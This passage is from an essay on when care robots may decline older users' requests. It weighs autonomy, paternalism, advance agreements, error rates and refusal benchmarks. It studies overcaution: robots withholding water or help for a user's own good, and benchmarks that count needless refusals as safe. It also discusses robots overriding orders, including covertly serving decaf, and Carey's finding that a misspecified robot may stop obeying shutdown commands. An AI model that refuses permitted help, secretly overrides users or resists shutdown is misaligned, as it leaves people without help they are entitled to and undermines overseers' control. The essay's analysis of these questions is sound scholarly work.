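| 37 professionals | The user, though some made exceptions for safety | Forcing her could make her resent the robot | It must not harm her, but fetching everything could make her less able |

One older participant in Hertfordshire who had spent four months in a chair wanted the robot to be more forthright, because people need a lot of persuasion to get up when they know it will hurt. Another, in Birmingham, objected that the robot couldn't know whether Marie was having a bad day, had an upset stomach or was hung over.

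The carers and professionals raised independence as a topic, but the older people's groups never did, although independence is what the refusal is supposed to protect. This may be chance, since the discussions followed no fixed questionnaire. But people who receive help may think first about who is in charge, while people who give it see their clients grow weaker.

Refusing to fetch the drink could also be dangerous. One older participant in Birmingham expected that Marie, left to herself, would not drink. Bedaf and colleagues accept this objection and conclude that the robot would eventually have to fetch the water.

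Giving in avoids the worst outcome, but it makes refusing a poor way to get Marie to walk. Once she knows that the robot gives in after an hour, she can wait in her chair, and the refusal only leaves her thirsty for that hour. If the robot holds out longer, it puts more pressure on her only by making her thirstier. The right moment to give in would also be hard to judge. Older people often feel less thirst than younger ones, so Marie might stop asking before she had drunk enough.

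Bedaf and colleagues consider their participants representative of the general population, which seems optimistic. Women made up 79% of the participants and all but one of the professionals. Most participants came through care organisations or personal networks, and many of the older ones already knew the robot from earlier sessions. In some groups, one person did much of the talking. The study is good evidence of what people worry about, but not of how many older people would accept such a refusal.

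### Sorell and Draper's order of values

Sorell and Draper developed an ethical framework for the same research project before analysing the focus groups. They list six values for the design of care robots: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to reach one's goals), safety, privacy and social connectedness. Autonomy normally comes first when these values conflict.

They mainly argue that adults don't lose the right to run their own lives by growing old. A forgetful or immobile 40-year-old is allowed to make his own mistakes and take the consequences. Anyone who wants to treat an older person differently must therefore show that something about her age impairs her ability to make decisions, and stiff legs don't impair it. Safety outranks autonomy only if the harm is serious. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her seat or use a walker, the robot should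 let her get up. She might also be able to switch off its reminders about the walker.

By this ranking, Marie should get her water. Later in the paper, however, Sorell and Draper allow that a robot could refuse to do what an older person could reasonably do for herself, or what "it might be good for her to do for herself". They think this would not necessarily work against her autonomy. They have in mind rehabilitation, in which physiotherapists coax patients through uncomfortable movements. They also regard avoiding company as a matter of taste, but working against a robot meant to keep a person independent as resistance to independence.

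As worded, this concession is too broad, because almost any chore might be good for somebody. Marie's pain and fear of falling are more than a matter of taste, and they don't show that she objects to being independent. If autonomy ranks above independence, she should decide how much pain her independence is worth.

The comparison with physiotherapy doesn't quite fit either. A physiotherapist may withhold help so that a patient stands up by himself, but the patient came for that purpose and the session ends after half an hour. Marie's robot is with her all day, and it is both her coach and her only way to get a drink without walking. Sorell and Draper recognise that one robot may act as companion, helper and enabler, and that people expect different things of each role. They suggest that whether the robot may insist could depend on what the person agreed to when it arrived.

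### Less autonomy now for more later

Heather Draper, the bioethicist who co-wrote that framework, gives carers more latitude in *Care, monitoring, and companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015). She and Jenkins conclude that carers can limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. They report that focus group members were open to such limits for safety.

The clearest support comes from the groups' discussion of another story in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016). Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he recently lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law then had to stay with him for days. He still doesn't want the robot to alert them whenever he falls. The predominant feeling in every group was that the robot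 should summon help after a fall whatever he wanted. Participants would give him some time to get up first and let him choose whom the robot alerted, but he would have to choose someone.

A designer who lets a lucid person refuse help after a fall should therefore expect objections. But participants already knew from the story what could happen if nobody came, and the extra work fell on Louis's relatives, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have wanted for his sake alone. Their answers also concern help that Louis refuses. They were much less comfortable with a robot that withheld help. In a third story, a robot does nothing for Nina, who has had a stroke, unless she asks politely. One older participant in Birmingham called this "dreadful".

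Applied to Marie, the argument from later autonomy runs roughly as follows:

1. If the robot fetches every drink, Marie will walk less and grow weaker.
2. If she grows much weaker, she will have to leave her home.
3. In a care home, other people would make many decisions that she now makes herself.
4. Refusing her a drink takes only one small decision away from her.
5. Therefore the refusal leaves her with more autonomy in the long run.

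Unlike an argument from health, this one may persuade people who put autonomy first. It resembles Mill's argument that people shouldn't be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. But selling oneself into slavery can't be undone, whereas Marie can start walking tomorrow, and having any one glass of water brought to her won't put her in a care home.

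For the same reason, refusing to fetch a single glass will not bring the intended benefit. Suppose the kitchen is ten metres from her chair and she wants six drinks a day. If she fetched them all herself, she would walk 120 metres a day, which might help if she kept it up for months. The fourth premise is therefore misleading, because the robot would have to overrule her about 180 times a month. It is also unclear when the robot could stop refusing, because muscles weaken again when people stop using them, whereas a rule meant to heal her ulcers could end when they healed. Jenkins and Draper's claim covers only short-term limits, so anyone who relies on it should set an end date and check whether the walking helps.

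Marie could also walk the 120 metres without going thirsty, for example by making six round trips to a window ten metres away. One Dutch professional suggested agreeing with her that she would watch television until six o'clock and then walk for five minutes.

If she turns that down too, the argument faces the deeper objection that other people can't manage her autonomy for her. Marie may prefer a few comfortable years to a longer and more strenuous time at home. If her nurse decides that the later years matter more, the nurse has taken over the most important decision. Marie will have to live at 81 with what she decides at 78, but a 40-year-old who smokes also has to live with that choice later, and participants pointed out that people are free to smoke.

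Jenkins and Draper also have an argument that doesn't depend on the user's own good. They think carers' interests count and should sometimes override a trivial wish. Their example is Louis's online poker, which could leave his relatives with debts. Marie's daughter could similarly complain that she will have to do more nursing if her mother stops walking. That is a reason for the two of them to discuss how much the daughter is willing to do, but it hardly entitles her to decide whether the robot brings her mother a glass of water.

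### The alcoholic's drink

Refusing to bring alcohol is easier to justify, because the drink itself does harm. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank. In one story, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, is too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her an alcoholic drink. In a second story, Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, can't move his right side after a stroke and wants junk food. For each story, respondents chose how often the robot should comply, from never to always, both if the patient owned the robot and if somebody else did.

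The poll received 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else did. Almost half of those who had answered "always" for a patient's own robot switched to "never" when somebody else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

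Anyone who came across the poll could choose to answer it, so it doesn't measure public opinion. "At least some of the time" also covers both an occasional drink and a drink on every request. The change in people's answers between the two kinds of ownership is more informative, because the same respondents judged both.

People can appeal to ownership to demand protection or obedience. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision making of a care robot*, which introduced the poll, quotes a respondent to an earlier poll about self-driving cars who wrote, "I bought the car. It should protect me." Emma could say that she bought the robot, so it should obey her even when that doesn't protect her.

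If a hospital lends Emma the robot, it has some say over the robot's work and could decide that the robot shouldn't carry whisky. But lending her the robot doesn't give the hospital authority over her drinking. She may still ask a neighbour to pour her a glass, and the hospital shouldn't have the robot hide the bottle. A rule based on ownership alone would also mean that a patient who could afford a robot would get its help, while one who had to borrow it would be refused.

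Even if Emma asks for whisky out of craving rather than choice, as a soft paternalist may think, she may still be able to understand and weigh the decision. Many people with an addiction can, and the robot can't tell from her request whether she is one of them. Refusing could also be dangerous, because some heavy drinkers have seizures or become delirious if they stop suddenly. A doctor who wants her to stop should plan the withdrawal with her instead of leaving it to the robot.

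Jenkins and Draper point out that bringing Emma the drink counts as helping her if assistance means giving people what they want, but perhaps not if it means serving their interests. A designer who writes "assist the user" into a robot's rules has to decide which meaning to use.

Some respondents proposed compromises. One suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, and another suggested that the patient and the doctor go through the programming together.

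### Omitting a favour and closing an option

A designer might deny that such refusals are paternalistic. If a friend won't bring you a whisky, he hasn't taken anything from you, and you are no worse off than before you asked. On this view, the robot is only declining to do a favour, which is quite different from pouring Emma's whisky down the sink.

On Dworkin's definition, an omission counts as paternalism only if it interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy. Whether it does depends partly on what else the person can do. Marie can still walk to get her water, though it will hurt somewhat and she might fall. Emma can't fetch anything, so she won't get her drink unless somebody visits, and a robot's refusal to open the cupboard affects her much as a locked cupboard would.

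Some participants in Draper and Sorell's study reasoned this way about Louis. They thought it acceptable that his relatives had taken away his walking sticks, because he still had a walking frame. They would also have let the family block poker on the robot, because he could gamble elsewhere.

On the account that the philosopher Seana Shiffrin published in 2000, people act paternalistically when they put their own judgement in place of someone else's, about a matter within that person's control, because they think their judgement is better. A refusal to help can fit this definition even if it doesn't close off an option. Suppose a woman asks a friend to help her put up some shelves, and he refuses because he thinks she asks for help too often and ought to learn to manage alone. His refusal is paternalistic even if she can hire a carpenter. It wouldn't be paternalistic if he refused because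 he was tired.

This fits Marie's case closely. She is entitled to decide how much she walks, and the robot would withhold the water because whoever wrote its rule thought she was deciding badly. A friend can refuse because helping would take up his evening. If the robot is charged and nobody else needs it, the only reason to refuse is that judgement about Marie.

Shiffrin also shows how a refusal to assist can avoid paternalism. Courts sometimes decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts, and critics accuse the courts of protecting people from their own bad decisions. She replies that a court may instead be refusing to help one party exploit the other. Similarly, a human carer could refuse to pour Emma's whisky to avoid taking part in the drinking, whatever Emma decides. A household robot has no conscience, but the people who make or lend it could object for the same reason as the carer.

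We could test their sincerity by asking what they would do if a neighbour brought the whisky. Their objection is to taking part if they would leave Emma to drink it, but if they would have the robot report the neighbour, they want to control her drinking. Even a sincere objection is weaker here than in the contract case, because Emma isn't exploiting anyone. It is hard to imagine anyone having a conscientious objection to carrying Marie's water.

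In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell argues that paternalism doesn't depend on force. He considers a government that offers gay men and lesbians free psychotherapy to change their sexual orientation, hoping to make them happier. Nobody has to accept, but he still regards the policy as clearly paternalistic. In his view, paternalism is objectionable because it implies that people can't judge well for themselves, and is wrong in the way an insult is wrong.

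If so, the robot's refusal could demean Marie even if she had a full bottle beside her chair. The insult can't be all that matters, though. A refusal might insult Emma whether or not she could walk to the cupboard, but if she can't, it also leaves her without the drink. Withholding help for someone's own good can therefore be paternalistic even when it is only an omission, and the more the person depends on the robot, the closer it comes to interference.

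One informal carer in Hertfordshire would have avoided the problem by never programming the robot to fetch for Marie. The motive might be the same, but if Marie knows from the start that the robot doesn't fetch drinks, she can ask her nurse to leave some bottles by her chair. If it usually brings water and then stops, she may have made no other arrangement.

### Agreements made in advance

The case for refusing is much stronger if Marie asked for the refusal herself. On a good day, she might tell her nurse that she wants the robot to make her come along for her drinks. This would be an advance agreement, in which she consents to behaviour she may later dislike.

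The focus groups often assumed such an agreement, though the story doesn't mention one. Older participants thought that the user should always be in control, but also that someone who had accepted a robot should cooperate with it. One French participant compared ignoring the robot to seeing a doctor and then not taking the medicine. These answers can be consistent, because a person in control of her life can make commitments, although Bedaf and colleagues call them inconsistent. But accepting the robot doesn't mean accepting everything it does. Marie may have wanted it only for the antibiotic reminders, just as a patient who doesn't take her medicine may still go back to the doctor.

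Marie's agreement also means less if she had no acceptable alternative. One older participant in Hertfordshire thought that Marie should pay some attention to the robot, but assumed that nobody had made her choose between it and a care home. An informal carer there wanted users to sign a statement that they were accepting a robot instead of going into a care home. If Marie signed under that threat, her signature would be poor evidence that she wants the robot to refuse her water.

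Draper and Sorell think it reasonable to hold people to an agreement if they had a proper chance to consider it. Ideally, someone would meet each user in person, explain what the robot can do, ask what she would find useful and tell her how to refuse or withdraw her cooperation. They suggest that a trial period without those options could show her what living with the robot is like, and that she might also try living without it. If she often broke the agreement, she would see the evidence and discuss it before anyone took the robot away. The discussion might show that the agreement itself was at fault.

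A trial without the option to refuse may be acceptable for reminders, if it has a fixed end, but not for drinks. The threat of removing the robot is also a problem, because it could put more pressure on Marie than any single refusal. Sorell and Draper see no objection to removing a state-funded, single-purpose device that goes unused, but point out that removing a care robot would also take away its other functions. If the robot were removed because Marie hadn't walked to the kitchen, she would also lose the reminders for her antibiotics.

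Ulysses made the best-known agreement meant to survive a change of mind. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be untied. He knew what would change his mind, the danger was death, and the ropes could come off once the ship had passed. Some psychiatric patients make similar agreements, asking in advance to be treated during a future manic episode even if they refuse treatment then.

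Marie's change of mind is different. If she agreed in September and finds in November that her leg hurts more than she expected, her later decision is better informed. She also made the agreement for her own benefit, so she can release the robot's makers from a promise to refuse her water. Her nurse and relatives can't keep the agreement in force against her wishes. Similarly, under English law, people who have capacity can withdraw an advance refusal of medical treatment at any time, and don't have to do so in writing.

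An agreement that ends as soon as Marie objects can still be useful, because the robot can remind her of her own reasons for walking instead of her nurse's. An agreement could also include a delay. While sober, Emma might ask the robot to wait an hour before bringing her whisky, and not to apply any change to this rule until the next morning. The craving may pass in that hour, and the decision remains hers. But she should choose the delay herself and have a doctor check that it is safe. If she begins to shake or becomes confused while she waits, the robot should call for medical help.

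When someone says "I have changed my mind", the robot could take these steps:

1. If she needs water, food, a telephone or help to reach the toilet, it helps at once and leaves the agreement for later.
2. Otherwise, it reminds her once of what she agreed and why, and asks whether she wants to suspend the agreement for the day or end it.
3. It does what she decides, after any delay that she chose earlier.
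4. If there is a specific sign that she no longer understands the decision, it fetches somebody who can talk to her.

People who agree to let a robot refuse them help may later forget that they can change their minds. Jenkins and Draper suggest revisiting people's decisions about their data at intervals, and it would make sense to do the same with these agreements.

Dementia makes advance agreements much harder to apply. Suppose a man asked the robot, while he was well, to limit him to two glasses of wine an evening because his father had drunk too much. Five years later he has dementia, has forgotten the agreement and asks for a third glass. He may not be able to revoke the agreement, since he doesn't know it exists. But he made it without knowing what his life would be like, and the wine may now be one of his few pleasures. People who know him have to decide how much his earlier wish should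 count. Until they do, the robot can keep to two glasses, because an evening without the third does him little harm. But it shouldn't falsely tell him that the bottle is empty.

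## How often a robot should decline, and how it should say so

Even with a good refusal rule, a robot will make mistakes, because it has to judge from a few words and a camera image whether the rule applies. A more cautious robot usually obeys fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones, so the designer has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

### When most objections are mistaken

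In this invented example, a household makes 1,000 requests a month, and 20 of them are harmful, meaning the robot has good grounds to decline them. A detector catches 90% of the harmful requests but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful requests and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of the 67 flagged requests, or about 27%, are harmful.

A robot that declined every request the detector flagged would turn down more than three harmless requests every two days. Most flags are wrong because harmful requests are rare, and a detector of incapacity has the same problem. Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly change this. If the detector caught all 20, the harmful share of flagged requests would rise only to 29%. If it still caught 18 but flagged just 1% of the harmless requests, the share would rise to about 65%.

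The robot could also ask a question before it declines. Suppose the answers clear 80% of the harmless requests that the detector flagged, but convincing answers also clear 10% of the harmful ones it flagged. The robot then declines about 26 requests, about 62% of them harmful.

| What the robot does | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests declined | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys everything | 20 | 0 | 0 |
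| Declines whatever the detector flags | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Asks about flagged requests, then decides | About 4 | About 10 | 67 |

Asking the person a question helps because the answer gives the robot new information. If someone wants the bread knife, for example, the robot may learn that there is a loaf on the table. Running the same detector again would probably repeat its mistakes.

Asking a question does little to stop someone who is willing to lie. If nine in ten of the flagged harmful requests got through because people lied, the robot would carry out about 18 of the 20, and the detector would be almost useless. But many harmful requests in a home are probably mistakes, such as asking for the wrong box of tablets, and a question gives the person a chance to notice.

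The best policy also depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *H* be the cost of carrying out a harmful request and *D* the cost of declining a harmless one. For the 67 flagged requests, the total costs are:

- 18*H* if the robot carries them all out
- 49*D* if it declines them all
- 1.8*H* + 9.8*D* if it asks first, not counting the nuisance of the questions.

With these figures, asking is best if *H* is between about 0.6 and 22 times *D*. Below that range, the robot should do as the person asks. Above it, the robot should decline at once, because the harm would be too great to risk even a few convincing answers leading it to help when it shouldn't.

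*D* varies from person to person. If a robot needlessly refuses to fetch a drink, a man who can walk to the kitchen is inconvenienced, but a man who can't walk may go thirsty for hours. The robot should therefore be more reluctant to refuse the people who depend on it most, and should ask them more readily what they mean.

### Disobeying to give people what they want

A robot might also depart from an order because the person is mistaken about how to get what she wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out mathematically when doing so would benefit her.

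In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action has features, such as how warm or how sweet a drink is, and its value to her is the sum of these features, weighted by how much she cares about each. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders.

She doesn't always order what is best for her. The probability that she orders an action *a* follows the rule

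P(*a*) ∝ exp(value of *a* / *β*),

where *β* measures how error-prone she is. If *β* is close to 0, she almost always orders the best action, and if it is very large, her orders are practically random. In their simulations, Milli and colleagues mostly set it to 2. If she then had to choose between tea and coffee, and tea was worth 4 points more to her, she would order tea 88% of the time. If tea was worth only 1 point more, she would order it 62% of the time. The model thus assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

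Milli and colleagues compare a robot's obedience with its "autonomy advantage." Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is how much more valuable the robot's action is, on average, than the action the person ordered. ("Autonomy" refers to the robot, not the person.) A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

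The main result is that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless her orders are always the best ones. This is because it compares the action she ordered with the alternatives, and departs from the order only if another action has a higher expected value, given everything it has learned from her orders. In the long run, it obeys only when her order is the best one, so the more mistakes she makes, the more it can gain. More mistakes also slow its learning, however, because her orders then give it less information.

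This result depends on the strong assumptions that the robot and the person want the same thing, that her preferences stay fixed, and that her mistakes follow the formula. Most of the analysis also assumes that each decision is independent of the one before. Most importantly, the robot's model must include everything she cares about.

Suppose a robot has learned that a woman sleeps badly after drinking coffee late in the day. One evening she orders coffee, and the robot brings decaf without telling her. This does her a favour if she forgot the time. But if she wants to stay awake because her daughter's flight lands at midnight, and the robot's model doesn't account for people staying awake on purpose, the robot has made her evening harder.

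In the simulations, a robot whose model left out relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Such a model can rule out some orders entirely. If it assumes that the value of tea only rises or only falls with more sugar, the robot will bring tea with no sugar or with two spoonfuls, but never with one. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still reached the full advantage eventually.

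Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features in the robot's model. They also suggest having the robot obey at first, for ten orders in their simulation, while it checks whether its model could account for each order taken alone. If the model fails too often, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

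Later work found that the problem extends to orders to stop. In "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018), Ryan Carey used the same kind of model to show that a robot may lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if its picture of what people value is wrongly specified. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on a weaker assumption, such as that one small module checked by engineers works correctly, rather than on the whole model being right. This is a good reason to keep a home robot's response to "stop" separate from its estimate of what the person really wants.

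The model also includes orders only as evidence of the woman's preferences, and her authority over her own evening has no weight in it. The robot in the model can't ask her what she means. Because the model includes only her interests, its conclusion that the robot should err on the side of obedience can't settle whether the robot should carry a hot pan past somebody else's child.

### A benchmark with simulated users

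In *When Robots Say No*, the December 2025 benchmark for robot refusals, Dmytro Kuzmenko and Nadiya Shvai give the robot more choices. A simulated person issues commands, and the robot sees an imperfect estimate of each command's risk, along with the person's trust and mood. It then chooses one of seven actions:

- comply
- refuse plainly
- refuse and explain neutrally
- refuse and explain with empathy
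- refuse, explain and offer a safe alternative
- ask for clarification
- propose an alternative without refusing first.

The robot's risk threshold changes with the person's state. In simplified notation, with trust and mood on scales from 0 to 1, the formula is

*threshold* = 0.5 + *c*₁ × (1 − *trust*) + *c*₂ × (1 − *mood*),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on the type of person, and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold and so makes refusal more likely. But their threshold-based robots refuse when the risk is above the threshold, so raising it should make refusal less likely.

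Suppose the estimated risk is 0.6 and the person is in the best possible mood. If she trusts the robot completely, the threshold is 0.5 and the robot refuses. If her trust falls to 0.5 and *c*₁ is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the robot obeys. Either the description or a sign in the formula is wrong. The error matters because the threshold also determines which refusals the benchmark counts as justified.

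A home robot should not accept more or less risk depending on its user's mood or trust. If someone tells it to carry boiling oil past a child, the danger to the child is the same whether or not that person is cheerful. Distrust may be a sign that the robot has been wrong before, but that is only a reason for it to ask more questions.

Kuzmenko and Shvai trained robots in four ways, all based on trial and error with rewards. One version had a memory of earlier steps. Another used masking, where software removed the option to comply when the risk looked high. A third had a limit on safety violations, with growing penalties for exceeding it. The researchers tested the robots with the types of person used in training, then ran a stress test with unfamiliar types and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates.

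| Training method | Harm, familiar users | Refusals per episode, familiar users | Harm, stress test | Refusals per episode, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 14.2 | 9.9% | 27.9 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 16.6 | 11.4% | 25.5 |
| With masking | 1.3% | 15.6 | 8.3% | 31.2 |
| With a violation budget | 1.5% | 16.9 | 8.9% | 30.1 |

"Harm" is the share of risky commands that the robot obeyed and that led to a safety violation. Risky commands obeyed without a violation don't count, so the figures understate how often the robot wrongly obeyed. Even a robot that obeyed everything scored only 70.2%, and one that refused above a fixed threshold scored 25.8%. According to the abstract, masking "eliminates unsafe compliance", but the table shows that some remained, especially in the stress test. All four robots refused far more often in that test than with familiar users, yet harm rose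 roughly sixfold, so a robot that refuses many commands isn't necessarily refusing the right ones.

When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the options to ask for clarification and to propose an alternative from their simulation, harm with familiar users rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The F1 score, which falls when a robot misses justified refusals or makes unjustified ones, dropped from 0.81 to 0.46. This supports asking before declining, but the simulation assumes that each question halves the noise in the risk estimate, and a real person may give a vague answer or none.

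The benchmark handles needless refusals less well. In one comparison, the fixed-threshold robot refused 10.6 times per episode, and 91% of its refusals counted as justified, leaving about one needless refusal per episode. A trained robot refused 19.2 times per episode, and 78% counted as justified, leaving about four. Yet the simulated people's average trust was 0.98 in the trained robot and only 0.26 in the fixed-threshold one.

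This is partly because of the formula for trust, in which harm lowers trust and safe outcomes and explanations raise it, but refusing a harmless request doesn't lower it. A real person would probably lose patience with such refusals. The trust level of 0.98 is also well above 0.7, the level the benchmark treats as balanced because people can trust a robot too much. The results are useful for comparing training methods, but they don't show how many refusals care home residents would tolerate.

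### What language models accept and refuse

Tests of language models show both kinds of error without simulated users. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of tasks. They told the chatbots that a model would control a robot with arms, receive accurate descriptions of its surroundings and be able to talk to people. The chatbots rated how difficult each task was and, in one version of the test, whether it was acceptable, but they didn't control a real robot.

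The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as stealing, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids. The numbers in the second column come from the version about acceptability, and those in the third come from the version about difficulty only.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
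| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| CoPilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

All four models accepted only one of the harmful tasks: moving mobility aids out of their users' reach without permission. This leaves someone who can't walk unaided stuck in a chair until somebody comes, though the models may have treated the task as tidying up.

Whether the chatbots accepted a task depended heavily on its wording. All four rejected "sexual predation" by name, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an order to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A care home manager could give much the same order, believing it would help detect falls. So a robot that recognises a wrong only when it is named would miss many of the requests it should decline.

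A harmless request can also look harmful without its context. In one task, the robot has to take a photo to somebody, say that everything will be safe if they hand over $200, and come back. In an office this sounds like blackmail, but Azeem and colleagues point out that it might be an ordinary sale in an art gallery. Asking about the photo would help the robot tell the two apart better than a stricter detector would.

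The chatbots also rated everyday tasks such as making coffee and washing dishes. ChatGPT and HuggingChat, which accepted harmful tasks most often, never rejected any of these. All the needless refusals came from Gemini and CoPilot, the more cautious pair. Simply asking whether a task was acceptable reduced the combined rate of wrong acceptances and wrong refusals from about a fifth of all answers to about an eighth. Each test ran only once, so these comparisons are rough.

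Azeem and colleagues count a needless refusal as undesirable but safe. They consider a model unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task, much as engineers would ground an aircraft after one critical failure. That standard makes sense for an industrial arm that can safely stand still. In a home, a robot that refused every task would meet the same standard while leaving a bedridden man without water.

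Errors may also affect some people more than others. In another part of the study, a version of GPT-3.5 gave low trust ratings to potential collaborators described as "blind", "mute" or "paralyzed". A robot that used such ratings to decide whose explanation to believe would refuse disabled people more often than other people who made the same requests.

The results appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the paper calls for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

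Results from 2023 chatbots are poor evidence of how 2026 models behave. Newer benchmarks for household robots mostly check whether a model avoids accidental dangers while doing an ordinary job, not whether it declines an openly harmful order. The most useful test of a refusal rule would measure how often the same robot refuses harmless requests and how often it obeys harmful ones, using the mix of requests that people actually make. A test in which half the requests are harmful can't show how often a refusal would be right in a house where only one request in fifty is harmful.

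### Explanations, alternatives and tact

Kuzmenko and Shvai tested how people react to different ways a robot can decline. They asked 54 people to read ten short stories in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky command. In one, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and the robot either complies, says it is worried that somebody could get hurt, or declines and offers to fetch a dolly. Participants saw one of three responses for each story and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

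Complying with a dangerous request scored 2.84 for trust, compared with 6.11 for a refusal that expressed worry and 6.20 for a refusal that offered an alternative. Participants rated the refusal with an alternative as the safest response and the one expressing worry as the most empathic. Both refusals scored clearly higher for trust than compliance, but the 0.09 gap between them is too small to favour either.

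The study doesn't show that explaining a refusal is better than a plain "no", because no participant rated a plain "no". Every command was also risky, so participants never judged a robot that politely refused something harmless. Their average age was 22, and most lived in Ukraine. An older person who needs the robot's help several times an hour may react differently.

Offering to fetch a dolly is also better than saying "I'm worried", because a household robot almost certainly doesn't feel worry, and some users may take the claim literally. The offer avoids that claim and gets the crate moved. But the alternative should serve the purpose of the original request. If a woman asks for whisky and the robot offers camomile tea every time, it is trying to change what she wants.

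An explanation can also reveal too much about other people. When Slavkovik and colleagues' nurse robot delays bringing one patient water to attend to another's emergency, it shouldn't announce the second patient's condition to the room. It could truthfully say that somebody needs urgent help, then tell the thirsty patient that it has asked a nurse to bring his water and when to expect it.

It is hard to program a robot to refuse tactfully. Linguists use the word "face" for a person's wish to be respected and not imposed on, and a remark threatens face if it suggests that the person has behaved badly. One proposal is that a refusal should threaten face in proportion to the seriousness of the wrong requested. In an experiment on such refusals, when the robot's answer did not match the seriousness of the request, participants found the robot inappropriately polite, direct or harsh, and liked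 it less.

Suppose a care home resident asks a robot to bring him biscuits from his neighbour's drawer. The robot need only say, "Those are Anna's. Shall I ask her for one?" A lecture on theft would humiliate him. If he asks the robot to take away Anna's walking frame so that she can't leave her room, "No, she needs it to walk" is better than a gentle hint, because a hint might suggest that the request is negotiable. The robot should also tell the staff what he asked it to do.

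A robot that asks a clarifying question before declining an improper order can mislead people about its moral intentions. If it asks only which object the person means, it seems willing to carry out the order. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams report experimental evidence of this effect in "Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms" (2019). They also found that such questions could weaken people's own sense that the action was wrong.

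The robot therefore shouldn't respond to the order to move the walking frame by asking "The grey one or the blue one?" If it needs to find out whether the request is innocent, it can state its concern when it asks: "She needs that to walk. Has she asked for it to be moved?" The robot can move the frame if she has, and otherwise it has already given its reason for declining.

People who live with a robot will hear it refuse repeatedly, and an apology that sounds considerate the first time may become tiresome. A user should be able to choose a shorter refusal, as long as the robot still tells her what it won't do, why, and how else she can get help.

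## Whether a duty to help, a refusal rule and respect are consistent

A designer who accepts both a duty to help and a rule for declining has to make three claims true of the same robot:

1. It must help the person it serves.
2. It may decline some of that person's requests.
3. It respects everyone it helps.

A duty to help and a refusal rule contradict each other only if the duty has no exceptions, and people who speak of a duty rarely mean one without exceptions. A taxi driver has a duty to take passengers where they want to go, but he doesn't break it by refusing to drive through a crowd.

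Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes it easy to check whether the duty to help, the refusal rule and respect are consistent. The formula O(*h* | *r*) means "the robot ought to help, given that the person has asked". O stands for "ought", *h* for helping, *r* for the request and the vertical bar for "given that". P stands for "may", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and *e* for an exception, such as danger to a bystander. "The robot ought" is still shorthand for what its designers and deployers require.

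A duty without exceptions also covers requests that endanger a bystander, so it implies

O(*h* | *r* ∧ *e*).

The refusal rule allows the robot to decline exactly those requests:

P(¬*h* | *r* ∧ *e*).

Being allowed not to help means not being obliged to help, so the robot is both obliged and not obliged to do the same thing. The contradiction disappears if the designer writes the exception into the duty:

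O(*h* | *r* ∧ ¬*e*).

A request either endangers a bystander or it doesn't, so the duty and the permission never apply to the same request.

The vertical bar differs from an ordinary "if". Early logicians tried to build conditional duties from a plain "ought" and an ordinary "if", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* counts these attempts as failures. Suppose that a robot ought to bring a woman water. If it brings the water, it ought not to tell her that none is coming. If it doesn't bring the water, it ought to tell her that none is coming. And it doesn't bring the water. These statements can easily all be true, but in simple systems they imply that the robot both ought and ought not to tell her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses such cases, in which one duty applies only because another has gone unfulfilled. With the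 bar, the duty to tell her is O(*t* | ¬*h*), where *t* stands for telling her, and no contradiction follows. A robot needs duties of this kind because it will sometimes fail to help or wrongly decline, and the person should then at least find out.

### Exceptions in the wrong order

An exception to a rule can itself have an exception. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) translates a rule for nursing-home robots into logic. Under this rule, the robot should open the curtains when a resident asks. If she is undressed, it should leave them closed and tell her why. But if she is also highly distressed, it should open them.

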